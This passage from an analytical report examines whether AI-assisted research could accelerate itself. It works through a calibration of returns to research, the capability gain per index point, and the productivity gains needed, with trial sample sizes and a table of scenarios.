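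The link from better models to faster research could also be tested directly. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial to measure the effect of extra capability on productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks, and warn that the result depends on the tasks chosen. Most existing tests cover software engineering, so they would mainly measure work that AI already does well.

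Such a trial needs many participants. If output varies between people by about 50 percent, detecting a 15 percent gain at two standard errors takes about 90 people in each group. Distinguishing a 15 percent gain from a 9 percent gain takes about 550 per group. Few companies could run a separate trial of that size for each of five activities.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

Those two percentages come from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who multiply together the returns exponent, the response of capability to software efficiency, and the response of research effort to capability. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the product is above 1.

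They set the exponent at 1. To estimate how capability responds, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the compute used to train them. The score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. To meet the condition, one more point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so on these numbers Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

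The actual gain per point is the least certain input. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup. Cunningham and colleagues spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, because studies had not clearly shown any speedup when the older model came out. That gives a gain of about 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three numbers 0.56. The table applies the same arithmetic to other measures of productivity.

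| Assumed gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Product (1 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4- to 2-fold, as technical workers reported to METR | 2–4% | 0.14–0.28 |
| Fourfold on labour only, with labour one-third of effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| Fourfold on all research effort | 9% | 0.56 |
| Eightfold, as in code merged up to the second quarter of 2026 | 13% | 0.84 |
| 45-fold, as in code contributed in the third quarter | 24% | 1.55 |

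The code figures don't belong in the calculation because they measure code output and compare different periods, but they show how much the answer depends on the choice of measure. The second row may be the most realistic way to use the survey. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI raises research output by less than it speeds up human tasks, because labour is only one input to research.

Spending on AI labour gives a separate check. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that one more point on the index is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying that percentage by AI labour's share of research spending gives the increase in research effort, so a 15 percent increase per point requires a share of at least half. With the 5 percent share estimated above from OpenAI's chart, the increase is only about 1 percent per point. This is probably too low,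 because it assumes that the company already spends the right amount on AI labour. If it did, its researchers probably wouldn't have quadrupled their spending on it in one summer.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the gain per point would have been 15 percent. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

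The threshold depends on which research activities AI speeds up. In the earlier example, with exponents of 0.5 and 1.5, each activity has a pass-through of one-half and receives half of the spending. If AI speeds up only the high-return activity, the average productivity gain across the company needs to be only 10 percent a point. If it speeds up only the low-return activity, the average needs to be 31 percent. An estimate of 9 percent could therefore be just short of the threshold or less than a third of it, and a single figure for the whole staff isn't enough to tell which.

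The 6.5 points also depend on the mix of research work. A faster kernel acts like more compute, so the assumption suits kernel work. Architecture gains have grown with scale, so their effect on capability may differ from that of compute, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales to test this. Scaffolding that helps with only one kind of task may barely raise an index that combines many benchmarks, even if it makes AI much better at research.

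The threshold can also rise as automation proceeds. If AI helps only the high-return activity, that activity's productivity has to rise by about 20 percent for each point while its pass-through is one-half. If costs add and rapid progress cuts the pass-through to one-tenth, its productivity has to rise by more than 100 percent for each point.
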